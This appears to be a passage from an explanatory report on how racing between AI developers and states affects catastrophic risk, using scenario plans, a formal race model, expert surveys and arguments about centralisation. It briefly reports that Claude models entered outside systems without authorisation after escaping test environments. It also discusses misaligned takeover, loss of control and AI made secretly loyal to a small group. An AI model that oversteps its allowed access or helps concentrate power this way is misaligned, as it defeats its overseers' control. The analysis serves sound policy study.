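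People often complain that Plan A is unrealistic, and the authors mostly agree that it is unlikely, as their odds show. But Kokotajlo argues that governments can change course quickly. He cites the Trump administration's move from opposing AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of Claude.

Another objection is that the scenario treats a race between the United States and China as the default. Constant talk of a race could make one more likely, and AI may cause so much disruption at home that both governments become cautious. If they do, there would be some restraint even without a formal deal, so a deal would add less. Kokotajlo's preference for starting with domestic rules partly addresses this concern.

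Sceptics of a fast takeoff would expect a smaller benefit too, because they think developers will have more time anyway. Kokotajlo replies that people have repeatedly predicted AI progress was about to stall, and that the barriers they named have usually been overcome within a couple of years. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, disagree on a more basic point and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Plan A's case for delay doesn't depend on that idea, since even a modest chance of disaster could justify some delay.

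### How much of the gap comes from racing?

The gaps between Greenblatt's plans can't be read as the effect of racing alone, because political will and safety effort change at the same time. The risk falls by 68 percentage points from Plan E to Plan A, in four steps:

| Step | Fall in risk | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| E to D | 30 points | A small team inside the company works on safety |
| D to C | 25 points | The leading company spends its lead on safety |
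| C to B | 7 points | The US government secures more lead time |
| B to A | 6 points | Countries cooperate |

The largest drop comes from the first step, which doesn't require less racing. In the second, the leader behaves differently, but its rivals may still race. The third could intensify the race with China. Only the last step clearly replaces competition between countries with cooperation, and it accounts for 6 of the 68 points.

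But the full effect of racing could be larger than 6 points, because by the time countries cooperate in this sequence, other changes have already removed most of the risk. Racing may also be why political will is low. If a company would gladly spend more time on safety but fears losing to its rivals, part of the 25-point gap between Plans D and C is due to racing. That wouldn't apply to a company whose leaders don't believe in the danger, since they would be careless even without rivals.

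Greenblatt does not estimate the risk from a careless developer that has no rivals. He puts the risk at 45 per cent when most of the company is careless and the race continues, and at 7 per cent when countries cooperate and invest heavily in safety. If the risk from careless developers without a race were 35 per cent, removing racing alone would lower the risk by 10 points, an attributable share of 22 per cent. If it were 15 per cent, the reduction would be 30 points, a share of 67 per cent. Both possibilities are consistent with all five of his estimates.

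Political will may also have causes that affect the risk directly. A frightening accident could lead governments to cooperate and teach researchers how AI systems fail, both of which would make a Plan A world safer. But it could also be a sign that AI is unusually hard to control. A campaign that brought about Plan A without such an accident might therefore reduce the risk by more or by less than Greenblatt's numbers imply.

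In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities: developing more capable AI safely (which he calls safety progress), evaluating risks, and restraining development when necessary. Less racing most directly affects the ability to restrain development, although it may also leave more time for the other two. Greenblatt's plans can differ in all three.

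The two futures in the AI Futures Project's example can differ in more than the amount of racing. Lifland and colleagues expect a risk cap to encourage companies to withdraw misaligned models, pay for closer monitoring and choose safer but less efficient designs. These measures could help even a company with no competitors, so the 35-point gap may overstate the effect of racing. The gap may also understate that effect, because racing continues under the cap, with three companies still competing and the United States still trying to stay ahead of China.

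Forecasters could narrow this uncertainty by estimating the risk with and without rivals while keeping developers' beliefs about the danger the same. Gan can run a similar test in his model by changing only the reward for winning.

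## What does a calibrated model of the race find?

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent if developers no longer gain by arriving first and nothing else changes. None of the scenario forecasts isolates the effect of competition in this way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents the model, which follows three developers, or labs, through the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The result depends on how the model represents progress, danger and the rewards of winning, and on several inputs that nobody has measured.

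### Progress, knowledge and two kinds of hazard

Each lab divides its computing power between three uses. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does with it. Capability runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and it rises at this speed:

speed = φ × √(xK)

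Here K is the lab's computing power, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ is the productivity of that research. More capable models do AI research faster, so φ increases tenfold over the takeoff period. A lab at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish.

Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22. Speed is proportional to the square root of the share, so a lab that halves its share keeps about 70 per cent of its speed. It also reaches the later stages with more computing power.

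Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against later models as well as the current one. At full speed S grows by 0.086 a month, enough to halve the hazard at any given capability and speed every eight months. The hazard has two sources:

monthly hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

The state hazard, h, comes from the models already in use, so it builds up month by month. The step hazard, k, comes from training a stronger model, which may behave in ways nobody foresaw. This second hazard depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The model assumes that the two sources contribute equally at full speed, and that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

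### Why a racing lab turns down a month's delay

Each lab chooses its research share once, for the whole takeoff period, to maximise its expected payoff:

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, where H is the cumulative hazard from all three labs. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The second factor discounts for a later finishing date, T, at a rate r of 0.25 per cent a month. The last factor is the lab's value, which is B whoever wins the race, plus a prize Π that the lab wins with probability p. Gan sets Π at three times B.

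Finishing early raises p. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. A one-month lead therefore improves the odds by about 8 per cent, and a one-year lead makes them 2.5 times as good. A lab that finished a year ahead of two rivals that tied would have a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three finished together.

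Suppose all three labs are going at full speed and one of them considers finishing a month later. The wait itself would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25 per cent. Its chance of winning would also fall from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, which would reduce its expected payoff by another 2.5 per cent, for a total loss of 2.75 per cent. The formula for this loss is r + κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half here.

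In return, the delay makes a catastrophe less likely. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if all three labs finished a month later. One lab's delay achieves only V/N, and the lab accepts it only if V/N at least covers the cost. Multiplying both sides by N gives:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. A racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

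A common rule delays all three labs together, so none falls behind the others. One of them still wins the prize, and the industry gets the full reduction in hazard. The rule therefore improves the labs' combined payoff whenever V ≥ r, where r is 0.25 per cent a month. The threshold for a racing lab is 33 times as high.

At full speed V is exactly 8.3 per cent, so a lab gains nothing by waiting alone. But if every lab waited one more month, the risk would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent, and the delay would reduce each lab's payoff by only 0.25 per cent.

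### Racing compared with a common rule

The common rule in the model sets the research share that maximizes the labs' combined payoff. That payoff excludes the losses a catastrophe would cause to everyone else, and counting them would presumably justify going even slower.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
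| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs, κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so even with a research share of 0.06 per cent, the labs would by the end be using roughly two fifths as much of it for research as racing labs do when they finish. This assumes that somebody keeps paying to double computing power every six months for nearly six years, even though the labs' products improve much more slowly.

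The labs would be far better off under the rule. In units of B, Gan's formulas give each lab an expected payoff of 0.48 if all three race and 1.59 if all three follow the rule. But a lab that raced at a 50 per cent research share while the other two followed the rule would expect about 2.24. Each lab therefore has good reason to support a binding rule, but also good reason to break the rule if it is voluntary.

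Adding labs speeds up the race because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the total hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. The threshold for accepting a month's delay rises from 5.0 per cent with two labs to 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. Each new lab in this model brings its own computing power, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model share a fixed pool of resources. If each new lab also brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises.

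The 12-month limit comes from Lifland and colleagues' estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. Under this limit, a common rule can remove only 28 percentage points of risk, instead of 69. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a foreign follower to the model and finds that even a domestic rule within such a limit can backfire. If the follower keeps racing, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the probability that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raises the probability for the world. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when the follower has very capable AI of its own and can catch up.

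The 47 per cent also assumes that labs keep using only 5 per cent of their computing power for safety while they wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a regulator who also controls that share. The lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats the full-speed development path up to a year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, the repeat needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. The remaining risk is 8 per cent, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in Gan's main assumption. Customers would get nothing for two years, and the policy would cost 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

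### One lab slowing down alone

If one lab adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 per cent by itself, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk drops to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Milder restraint does about as well relative to a common rule of the same strictness:

| One lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one lab slows | Risk if all three slow equally |
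|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The lone lab does better than this on cumulative hazard, achieving about two fifths of the common rule's reduction. That is more than its one-third share of the industry because its two rivals also slow down a little. But the rivals still create enough hazard to keep the probability of catastrophe high. If they did not slow down at all, that probability would be about 61 per cent.

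When one lab slows down, its rivals might even speed up. Near the starting point, they slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is less. With three labs, the threshold is three times B. Gan sets the prize exactly at this threshold, so rivals don't react to a very small slowdown. Nobody knows whether the real AI industry is above or below it.

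The lab that slows down gives up almost all chance of the prize, and its expected payoff falls from 0.48 to about 0.38 even though the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This supports Anthropic's argument that it cannot follow the strictest safeguards alone. It also gives some support to people who want a company to slow down anyway, since the lower risk would be a very large benefit to the world.

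### What safety audits can do

In Gan's model, the White House Accord does not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much from finishing a month earlier. Turning the Accord into law would make its audits binding but would not change this incentive.

Audits could still lead labs to do more safety work. If every lab used 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the minimum that Lifland and colleagues suggest, the risk would drop from 75 to 53.6 per cent. By the model's formulas, it would drop further, to about 46 per cent, if labs kept their research share at 50 per cent. But safer development makes a delay less valuable, so labs would raise that share to 75 per cent and lose about a quarter of the reduction in risk. Under a common rule on research shares, the same amount of safety work would leave a risk of 4.1 per cent.

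The increase to 75 per cent is probably too large, because it leaves no computing power for customers. The labs in the model lose nothing by this, since they earn nothing until the takeoff period ends. A real company needs revenue to pay for its chips, which would limit how far it could shift computing power into research.

The model may also understate the Accord's benefit by treating speed and safety checks as separate. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. The Accord says that companies should fix such problems when auditors find them. If a company holds back a model until it has done so, the audit also slows development. The size of this effect depends largely on how strict the auditors are and who supervises them. Trump told reporters that he would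 name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### How much does the contest for the prize explain?

Two things make the labs go faster than the common rule would. One is the contest for the prize. The other is that each lab counts only a third of the hazard its research creates, because the rest of the harm falls on its rivals. Economists call a cost of this kind an externality. Gan removes each of them separately and then both together:

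| Contest for the prize | Hazard a lab counts | Fall in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One third | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| No | One third | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Yes | All that its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No | All that its own research adds | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if labs already count all the hazard they create, the risk is down to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent.

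The order matters because each force strengthens the other's effect. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a safety benefit as a lab that counts all of it before it will give up any private gain, including a better chance of the prize. Neither force alone leads to much research, so the race is fast only when both are present. Averaging the two orders is a reasonable way to divide the blame between the forces, but the average doesn't predict the effect of any policy.

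Someone considering a policy should instead start from the world as it is. If labs count only a third of the hazard today, a policy that only removed the contest would lower the risk by 63 of the 75 points. This attributable share, 84 per cent, is lower than the 91 per cent because the 75 points include the risk that remains even under the common rule. If a very effective liability law had already made labs count all the hazard they create, removing the contest would lower the risk by only 27 points. Supporters of liability and supporters of a speed limit could therefore each claim most of the same reduction.

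The contest explains less when the danger is lower. Gan recalculates the model with a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, a figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100:

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
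| Part closed by removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

In the 25 per cent case, a month's delay at the racing speed lowers the cumulative hazard by only 0.017, so labs need less incentive to reject the delay. The contest has to account for only about 1 percentage point of the threshold instead of 7.5, and on average the externality explains more of the gap than the contest does. The common rule removes 21 points of risk rather than 69. The assumed baseline therefore affects both how large the benefit is and why it arises.

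### Publishing every finding

Open research could remove both forces at once. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also bring forward everyone's finishing date and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so a lab deciding whether to do more research would weigh danger against delay as the whole industry would. In Gan's model, labs in this position slow down to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to.

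Real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and a three-month lead improves its odds against each rival by 25 per cent. A lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up that research. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which this version of the model leaves out. Releasing an AI model without the research behind it would not create the shared frontier.

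For a similar reason, Lifland and colleagues think it would be less attractive for the United States to publish all its AI research alone than as part of an international deal. They add that this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the findings anyway. Their domestic proposal covers only safety research, so developers would still compete on capabilities.

### When does delay lower the hazard?

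In the model, slowing down gives labs more safety knowledge by the time they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them to that level's state hazard for more months. Slowing down changes the step hazard of a given advance only through the extra knowledge. At the racing speed, another month of learning lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108 and another month of exposure raises it by 0.026, for a net reduction of about 0.083 (figures are rounded).

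Without any safety learning, every delay would only add exposure and so raise the risk. A racing lab would not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require it. The case for pacing in this model therefore depends entirely on researchers learning something useful in the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan writes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

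For a short pause that keeps safety spending at its usual level, the condition is simple. The pause lowers the total hazard if:

monthly growth in safety knowledge × hazard still to come > monthly state hazard

At the start of the takeoff period, the left side is 0.086 × 1.39, or about 0.12, while the state hazard on the right is only about 0.002, so a pause would lower the risk by far more than it adds. But 17 months into a full-speed takeoff, the left side is 0.057 and the right side is 0.18, so pausing for a month with the new models still in use would raise the risk. It would lower the risk only if safety research were more than three times as productive by then.

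Lifland and colleagues could agree that delay is worthwhile, but they take almost the opposite view of when it should happen. They value late delays more because they expect highly capable AI to help with safety research, while Gan's race model keeps the productivity of that research constant. The model also includes no hazard after the takeoff period ends, which makes knowledge gained near the end look less useful than it would be if the danger continued. A lab that withdrew its latest models during a pause would also avoid much of the exposure.

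In the model, a year's pause at the beginning leaves a risk of 40 per cent, while using a lower research share to spread the extra year over the whole takeoff period leaves 47 per cent. The early pause lowers risk more because all the extra learning comes before any advance in capability, and because it doesn't lengthen the dangerous final months.

### What happens when the inputs change?

That 40 per cent is an input to the model and, like the 75 per cent, began as an illustrative judgement by the AI Futures Project. The project was judging a cap on each company's risk, but Gan applies the figure to a different policy, an initial 12-month pause in the growth of computing power, and uses it to work out how quickly safety knowledge builds up. If the pause would instead leave a risk of 60 per cent, safety research must be a quarter less productive, and the three labs then race at a 95 per cent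 research share with a risk of 89 per cent. If the pause would leave 15 per cent, the racing risk is 59 per cent. In both cases, removing the contest first still closes more than 90 per cent of the gap.

The racing speed is also an input. Gan assumes that labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chooses κ so that they want to spend that much. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce this spending if labs weigh costs and benefits as the payoff formula assumes. It cannot show that competition causes the spending. A company whose leaders don't believe in the danger could choose the same speed without any contest, and the calculation would wrongly attribute its behaviour to the prize.

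An independent measurement of κ would be a good test of the model, because halving κ lowers the risk from 75 to 49 per cent and doubling it raises the risk to 81 per cent. Researchers could try to estimate κ from how many customers a company gains by releasing a better model a month before its rivals. They would also need to know the size of the prize, since a small prize that depends heavily on speed can have the same effect on a lab as a large one that depends on it less.

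The model does not work if the assumed risk is too low. Removing the contest first closes 58 per cent of the gap if the full-speed risk is 20 per cent, and 35 per cent of the gap if it is 15 per cent. Below about 11.8 per cent, impatience and the externality alone would push labs past a 50 per cent research share, which leaves no role for the contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. Those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable risk should be higher, but many researchers' estimates might still be below 11.8 per cent.

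Takeoff speed causes fewer problems. If the full-speed takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule leaves a risk of 4 per cent rather than 6, and removing the contest first still closes 92 per cent of the gap. If it lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on a 50 per cent research share, and with κ kept at 0.075 they settle on 95 per cent. When Gan varies the inputs one at a time, the share of the gap closed by removing the contest first ranges from 69 to 96 per cent.

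These checks do not change the model's basic structure. Each lab fixes its research share for the whole takeoff period, so it cannot slow down after a warning or speed up when a rival gets close. This rules out the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each firm holds back because its rival would otherwise respond. If real companies can sustain such restraint, racing would be less dangerous than the model implies, and there would be less risk for a common rule to remove.

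## Would less racing reduce several risks at once?

Gan's model includes only one kind of catastrophe, but many people who want less racing hope it would reduce several dangers at once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls race dynamics a risk amplifier, meaning a condition that makes misuse, misaligned AI and wider social harms more likely and more severe.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) bases its argument on the idea that less racing would reduce several risks at once. It lists five ways AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls an obedient AI, preventive war, a cascading breakdown of social systems, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each behave as intended. These risks depend on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has reason to worry about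 the others. Solving alignment would remove only the first.

The argument assumes, based on earlier work such as Armstrong and colleagues' model, that racers give up some safety for speed. It does not measure how much racing adds to any of the five risks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step toward a catastrophe needs its own evidence, because support for one step does not establish the whole path. The steps from racing to harm, and the evidence for them, differ between risks.

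### Loss of control

Racing speeds up AI development and reduces safety work. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study the AI systems at each level of ability, and to use them as assistants, before more capable systems replaced them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that researchers would reach every new level having made less progress on safety. Researchers can learn more from each generation of AI if they have longer to work with it. This is true even if safety research advances mainly when researchers have better AI to work with, so it partly answers a common argument for racing.

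Racing can also make safety tests less useful, because a test that finds a model dangerous lowers the risk only if somebody can then stop its training or hold back its release. Much safety research consists of such tests, or of forecasts and audits with the same purpose, so racing could reduce both the amount of safety work companies do and the value of the work they still do.

The evidence for this path is mostly theoretical. Hill and Stein's work on proteins shows that competition can lower the quality of research, and AI companies' policies show that it affects what the companies promise. But nobody has measured competition's effect on the chance of losing control of an AI system.

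The race between companies matters most directly, because companies decide when to train and release models. The race between states makes governments less willing to restrain them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the race between states encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate and joint safety research. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials who consider defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

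A gradual transfer of power to AI has a different cause. Businesses and governments may hand over more and more decisions because rivals that do so operate faster or at lower cost. This is competition between the users of AI, and it could continue even if only one company developed the technology.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Racing affects misuse largely by discouraging safeguards. As Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, safeguards put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large. Speed also matters because defenders need time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that keeping powerful AI away from malicious users depends partly on laws and public institutions, which better AI cannot speed up at will. Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from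 theft also takes time. In 2025, they put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They thought no quick fix could raise a company to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

An attacker needs only one poorly protected model, so the least careful developer can matter more than the average one. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a model that gives attackers serious help, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. If less racing cuts the individual chance to 2 per cent for four developers but leaves the fifth at 10 per cent, the overall chance is still 17 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if all five fall to 2 per cent. A rule that binds only American companies could therefore leave much of this risk in place.

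The evidence here is also indirect. Safeguards clearly put some burden on developers, but that does not show how many safeguard failures competition causes. Attackers also need a motive, and often materials and skill, which a race between companies does not give them. A race between states, however, gives governments a reason to build their own AI cyberweapons.

### War and nuclear instability

Rivalry itself matters more for war than for any other risk. A government could attack because it fears a rival's progress, even if every AI company tests its models thoroughly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore classifies war as a second-order effect, which comes from the race to develop AI rather than from its use. On this view, managing relations between countries would do more to prevent war than changing how companies develop models.

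In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reason for racing, the belief that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, is also a reason to expect an attack on a country developing it. Rendall and colleagues take this danger seriously but give reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

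Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways in which AI could weaken it:

- Autonomous weapons could disable command systems or the nuclear weapons themselves.
- AI analysis of intelligence could reveal the positions of submarines and missiles.
- AI advice could speed up military decisions until nobody has time to correct a mistake.

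A state might put its forces on hair-trigger alert merely because it believes a rival has such abilities. Faster development makes this worse by leaving diplomats less time to negotiate limits. But Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI advice could prove more reliable than human judgement.

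States have started preventive wars before, but none over AI, so history is only a loose guide. The benefit of less racing also depends on how hard the US and Chinese governments are racing now. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which suggests that it has not consistently raced either. If they are right, ending today's racing between states would remove little of the risk of war, and preventing a more intense race later would help more.

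### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate 24 risks from AI, including "competitive dynamics". They defined this as developers or states racing for economic or strategic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished every round.

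Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming the world continues as usual and once assuming governments and organisations take "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

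These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
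| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Competition therefore tied for the highest severity, but the experts thought it less likely to cause a catastrophe than three of the other four risks. One expert expected companies to release models they knew would probably do harm, as car and chemical makers had done with their products. Another thought AI companies could reduce racing among themselves fairly easily, for example by setting up a jointly owned insurer that sets minimum standards, but was less sure about the race between states.

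The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in each average, and individual answers varied far more. If all 68 experts answered, the interval for competitive dynamics implies a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, most experts probably gave figures below the average while a few gave much higher ones. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe in general.

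They also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, especially about their own field. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

The 16.6 per cent is the experts' judgement of how likely competition is to lead to a catastrophe. They did not estimate how often the same catastrophe would have happened anyway, so the total risk could fall by less than that without racing. For example, a model that helps someone build a biological weapon after a rushed release might also have done so after a slow one. If 10 of the 16.6 percentage points would have remained without racing, ending racing would lower the risk by only 6.6 points.

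Comparing the two scenarios also doesn't isolate the effect of competition. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition falls by more than half with precautions, a larger proportion than for dangerous capabilities or for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts may consider competition easier to deal with. But the precautions could include anything from better testing to new laws, and the experts may have imagined different ones.

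### Why the reductions cannot simply be added

Suppose over some period there is a 20 per cent chance of losing control of AI, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse and a 5 per cent chance of a lasting dictatorship. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 31.6 per cent.

If less racing halves each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe drops to 16.6 per cent, a fall of 15.0 percentage points. Adding the separate reductions of 10, 5 and 2.5 points would give 17.5, which is too large because it double-counts futures that would have had more than one of the catastrophes.

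The true figure depends on how much the risks overlap. If misuse and dictatorship happened only in futures where people also lost control of AI, the total risk would be 20 per cent, and halving each risk would lower it by 10 points. If at most one of the three could happen, the total would be 35 per cent, and halving each risk would lower it by 17.5 points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give one reason the risks might tend to exclude each other. If AI proves easy to control, an AI takeover becomes less likely, but the people in control may be better able to misuse it.

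The same problem affects the figures from the Delphi study. Adding the table's five chances of catastrophe gives 90 per cent, and treating them as independent gives 63 per cent. The total would be only 21.5 per cent if every catastrophe in the other four categories also counted as one from dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability. They think the outcomes are probably correlated, and they acknowledge that some categories overlap. For example, the rushed release of a model that then helps terrorists could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

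### When one catastrophe leads to another

Double counting can also happen when one catastrophe causes another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars other than those between great powers could make a loss of control more likely. Armed forces might deploy unreliable AI, or give it dangerous powers, where faults would be hard to notice and correct. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses because there is little direct evidence for it.

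Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic war, that two fifths of such wars would lead to a loss of control, and that there is an 8 per cent chance of losing control without a war. The total chance of losing control is then 10 per cent, including 2 points from war. Adding this to the 5 per cent chance of war gives 15 per cent, but that counts the 2 points twice, so the chance of at least one of the two catastrophes is 13 per cent.

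If less racing between states halves the chance of war and changes nothing else, the risk of war falls by 2.5 percentage points and the risk of losing control falls by 1 point. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls by only 2.5 points, because every loss of control prevented this way would have followed one of the prevented wars. Adding the two reductions to get 3.5 would count those cases twice.

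Adding the reductions is correct for estimating the expected number of catastrophes. That number is useful when each catastrophe does separate harm, as two pandemics several years apart would. It is less useful if one of them would be permanent, because a second catastrophe after human extinction would do no further harm.

### Concentration of power

Racing between states can concentrate power by giving governments a reason to work in secret and put a small group in charge of the most capable AI. Katzke and Futerman count damage to liberal democracy among the main dangers of a race to superintelligence. But competition between developers also spreads power, because no single company or official controls all of the most capable systems. Less racing could lower or raise the risk of concentrated power, depending on how the race ends.

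The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a healthy lead over China and then use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes that China would not start a war to prevent it and that the US government would use its lead to make AI safe. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator within the United States.

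Another way to end the race between American companies is to merge them into one project, perhaps under the government. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out arguments on both sides. A single project would have no Western rival to beat. It could combine the companies' computing power, which might give it a larger lead over China and more time to pause when the danger is greatest. It would also have fewer security systems for spies to attack and easier access to government protection.

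Security is one of the stronger arguments for government involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without the government's help. Better security would also make it harder for terrorists and other groups to obtain dangerous models, so merging AI developers into one government-backed project could reduce misuse as well as racing.

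Forethought thinks a coup would probably be easier if a single project built all the most capable AI, which is one argument for having several developers. Few outsiders would have the expertise to discover that somebody had secretly made the AI loyal to a small group. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to others, so the gap between its abilities and the public's could grow. And it would probably work more closely with the president than any one of several companies would, which would remove another independent centre of power.

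A merger might not reduce racing much. Teams within the project could still compete, and China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might also find it politically harder to pause. The companies would lose any incentive to compete on safety, and regulation might have reduced the harmful side of their competition without a merger. Forethought tentatively thinks centralising would probably do more harm than good because it risks concentrating power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

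Much depends on how the project is designed. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that a badly designed project could damage national security more than the current system does. Her proposals include a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, emergency pauses that either staff or leaders can start, protection for employees who object, and a plan for responding to an attempted internal power grab. Forethought had already questioned whether such checks would last. A company competing for customers has to give them access to its products to survive, whereas a government can more easily abandon its own rules once it has the most powerful AI.

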